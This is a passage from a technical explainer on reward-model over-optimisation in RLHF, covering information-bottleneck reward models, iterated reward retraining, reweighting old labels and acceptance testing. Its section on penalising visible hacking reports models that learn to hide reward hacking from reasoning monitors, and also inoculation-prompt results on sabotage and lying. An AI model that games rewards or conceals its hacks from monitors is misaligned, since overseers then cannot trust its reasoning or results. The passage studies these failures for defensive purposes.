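$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_w)\,\|\,\psi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_l)\,\|\,\psi\big)\Big],$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers and $\psi$ is a standard normal distribution. The bracket is a charge for the information that the list carries about each answer. The model has a reason to keep a feature only if it predicts preferences well enough to cover this charge. That should remove accidental patterns, but a feature such as length will survive if it really does predict the labels.

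Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking tended to have unusual values of $s$. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ for the starting model's answers. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 on each has a distance of about 5, almost all of it from the second feature. Subtracting a multiple of $D$ from the reward discourages such answers without requiring the policy to keep the same wording, as a KL penalty does.

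The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did with InfoRM and this distance penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's reward | Helpful prompts: wins | Helpful prompts: losses | Harmless prompts: wins | Harmless prompts: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 73.9% | 10.4% | 77.1% | 4.3% |
| Standard with KL penalty | 64.8% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 38.1% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 14.7% |
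| Ensemble, lowest score | 50.2% | 16.3% | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| InfoRM without distance penalty | 31.5% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 19.6% |

The full method, InfoRM with a distance penalty, won more comparisons than it lost against every other method, but its lead over a plain KL penalty was small on harmless prompts. Without the distance penalty, InfoRM won 29.7% of its comparisons with the plain KL penalty on those prompts and lost 37.8%. For this model, the mean ensemble did better against the full method than the more cautious ensemble did, but for Llama2-7B the more cautious ensemble did better, so the best way to combine reward models seems to vary.

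The distance can also serve as a warning during training. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would be that far away, assuming a normal distribution. A rising share of flagged answers suggests that the policy's answers are becoming unlike the starting model's. They aren't necessarily worse, because an unusually good answer can also be far from the starting model's.

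### Refreshing the reward

Penalties and ensembles reduce how strongly training favors answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Alternatively, training the reward model on new comparisons between the policy's current answers can help it score such answers more accurately.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the benefit. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Split a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round gains $\frac{d}{k}\big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so $k$ rounds gain

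$$d\,\big(a - b\log d + b\log k\big).$$

The extra gold score from using $k$ rounds instead of one is $b\,d\log k$. With the constants used earlier, $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, a single round peaks at $d \approx 4.5$ with a gold score of 1.8. Four rounds over the same distance would reach 4.3. Going from one round to two adds 1.24, and adding another 1.24 takes two more rounds.

This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up, with each round continuing where the last one stopped. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds become too short, but they did not test it.

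In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. They ran most set-ups with eight seeds.

Retraining the reward model helped, especially far from the base model. Beyond a KL of about 200, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of the same size from every round, gave smaller gains, and averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than keeping all the data. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds,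 and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Restarting the policy from the original supervised model in each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, training never recovered from the damage done in the first two rounds, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety in the policy's answers, which leaves less for a better reward to reinforce. Averaging the weights of the old starting point and the trained policy gave results that improved from round to round, but the runs with the worst early damage still did not recover.

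The formula describes only rounds that each start from the previous round's policy, which was the least successful version in the experiment. A developer with a damaged policy should therefore correct the reward and restart from the base model, or from a checkpoint saved before the damage, even though this discards some training.

If new labels are too expensive, Ackermann and colleagues propose reusing the old ones. They retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

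$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. The method needs no new answers or labels, but it can't teach the reward model about an exploit that never appears in the old comparisons.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with two corrections to the reward. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points, and each came from a single seed.

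The reweighting may explain little of this gain. For long answers the weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{50}$ into about 1.05 and leaves the pairs with almost equal weights. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the base model. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not have the same effect.

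### Penalising visible hacking

Once a developer can recognise an exploit, subtracting points whenever it appears can work if the penalty depends on what the model did. A penalty on what the model writes about its actions can teach it to stop mentioning them.

Suppose a shortcut adds 1 point to the reward and mentioning it in the written reasoning subtracts 2. Honest work scores 0, an admitted shortcut scores −1 and an unmentioned shortcut scores 1, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

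A small training run described in Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon shows this pattern (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google analysed the existing run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

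If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The model failed to mention about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have shown a small improvement while hacking increased.

The best evidence of the cause is a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process. The model in that run discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run. It is safer to use the reasoning only to find exploits, then protect the test file or correct the judge so that the exploits no longer increase the reward.

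Anthropic has tested a different response, which is to expect some reward hacking during training and limit its wider effects. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Models trained this way deceived and sabotaged much less than models trained with strict warnings against hacking. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. The method doesn't correct the reward, so it doesn't fix answers that have become worse because the model exploited it.

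### An acceptance test

When a developer tries several remedies and keeps the one that scores best, the winning score is biased upward, just as it is when choosing a checkpoint. The final test should therefore use prompts that were not used to train the model, choose the remedy or set its strength. The developer should choose the prompts, the measure and the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing any results.

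The judge should also be new. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training comparisons and graded the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, but a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4.1 nano's mistakes could have produced the same rise. A judge used to choose the stopping point or the penalty strength is also no longer independent. Human raters are the best choice if they have enough time and expertise to notice the errors that matter. At least some of them should grade without the training rubric.

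The main comparison is between the remedied model and the base model. Beating the failed model isn't enough, since the medical model trained with ProRubric did that and still scored well below its base on appropriateness. The second comparison is with the best early checkpoint of the original run, judged on the same new prompts, because a remedy that can't beat that checkpoint isn't worth the extra effort.

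Showing that the remedy works in general requires several training runs. In an invented example, five models fine-tuned with different seeds each answer the same 400 new prompts, and raters compare their answers with the base model's. The fine-tuned models win 56%, 53%, 58%, 51% and 57% of the comparisons. The mean is 55%, and the standard error across runs is 1.3 points.

All five runs answered the same prompts, so that figure doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. Averaging the five results on each prompt and calculating the standard error across prompts gives an estimate of this variation. If it is 1.8 points, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.2$, and the 95% interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. The remedy probably beats the base model, but the gain could be too small to matter.

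A remedy can also pass all of these checks only because it slowed training. With a lower learning rate or a strong KL penalty, the policy may still be near its peak when the run ends, even though more training would lead to the same decline. Leaving out rubric criteria at random partly had this effect, since it delayed the decline but hardly changed the peak gold score.

To find out, the developer can score every run with the original proxy and compare gold scores at the same proxy reward, as well as at the same step. In this invented case, the base model's gold score is 0.45:

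| Run | Best gold score | Gold score at step 600 | Gold score when the original proxy reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remedy A | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Remedy B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Remedy A only delayed the problem, although both remedies seem to have fixed it at step 600. Keeping the original run's best checkpoint would have worked just as well as Remedy A. Remedy B reached a higher peak gold score and kept most of its gain at the same proxy reward. If training on a corrected reward never raises the original proxy that high, another test is to train well beyond the planned number of steps and see whether the gold score falls.

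Slowing the decline can still be useful, because it gives the developer more time to notice the peak. But the developer then needs to keep the stopping rule and repeat the test whenever a later run trains for longer.
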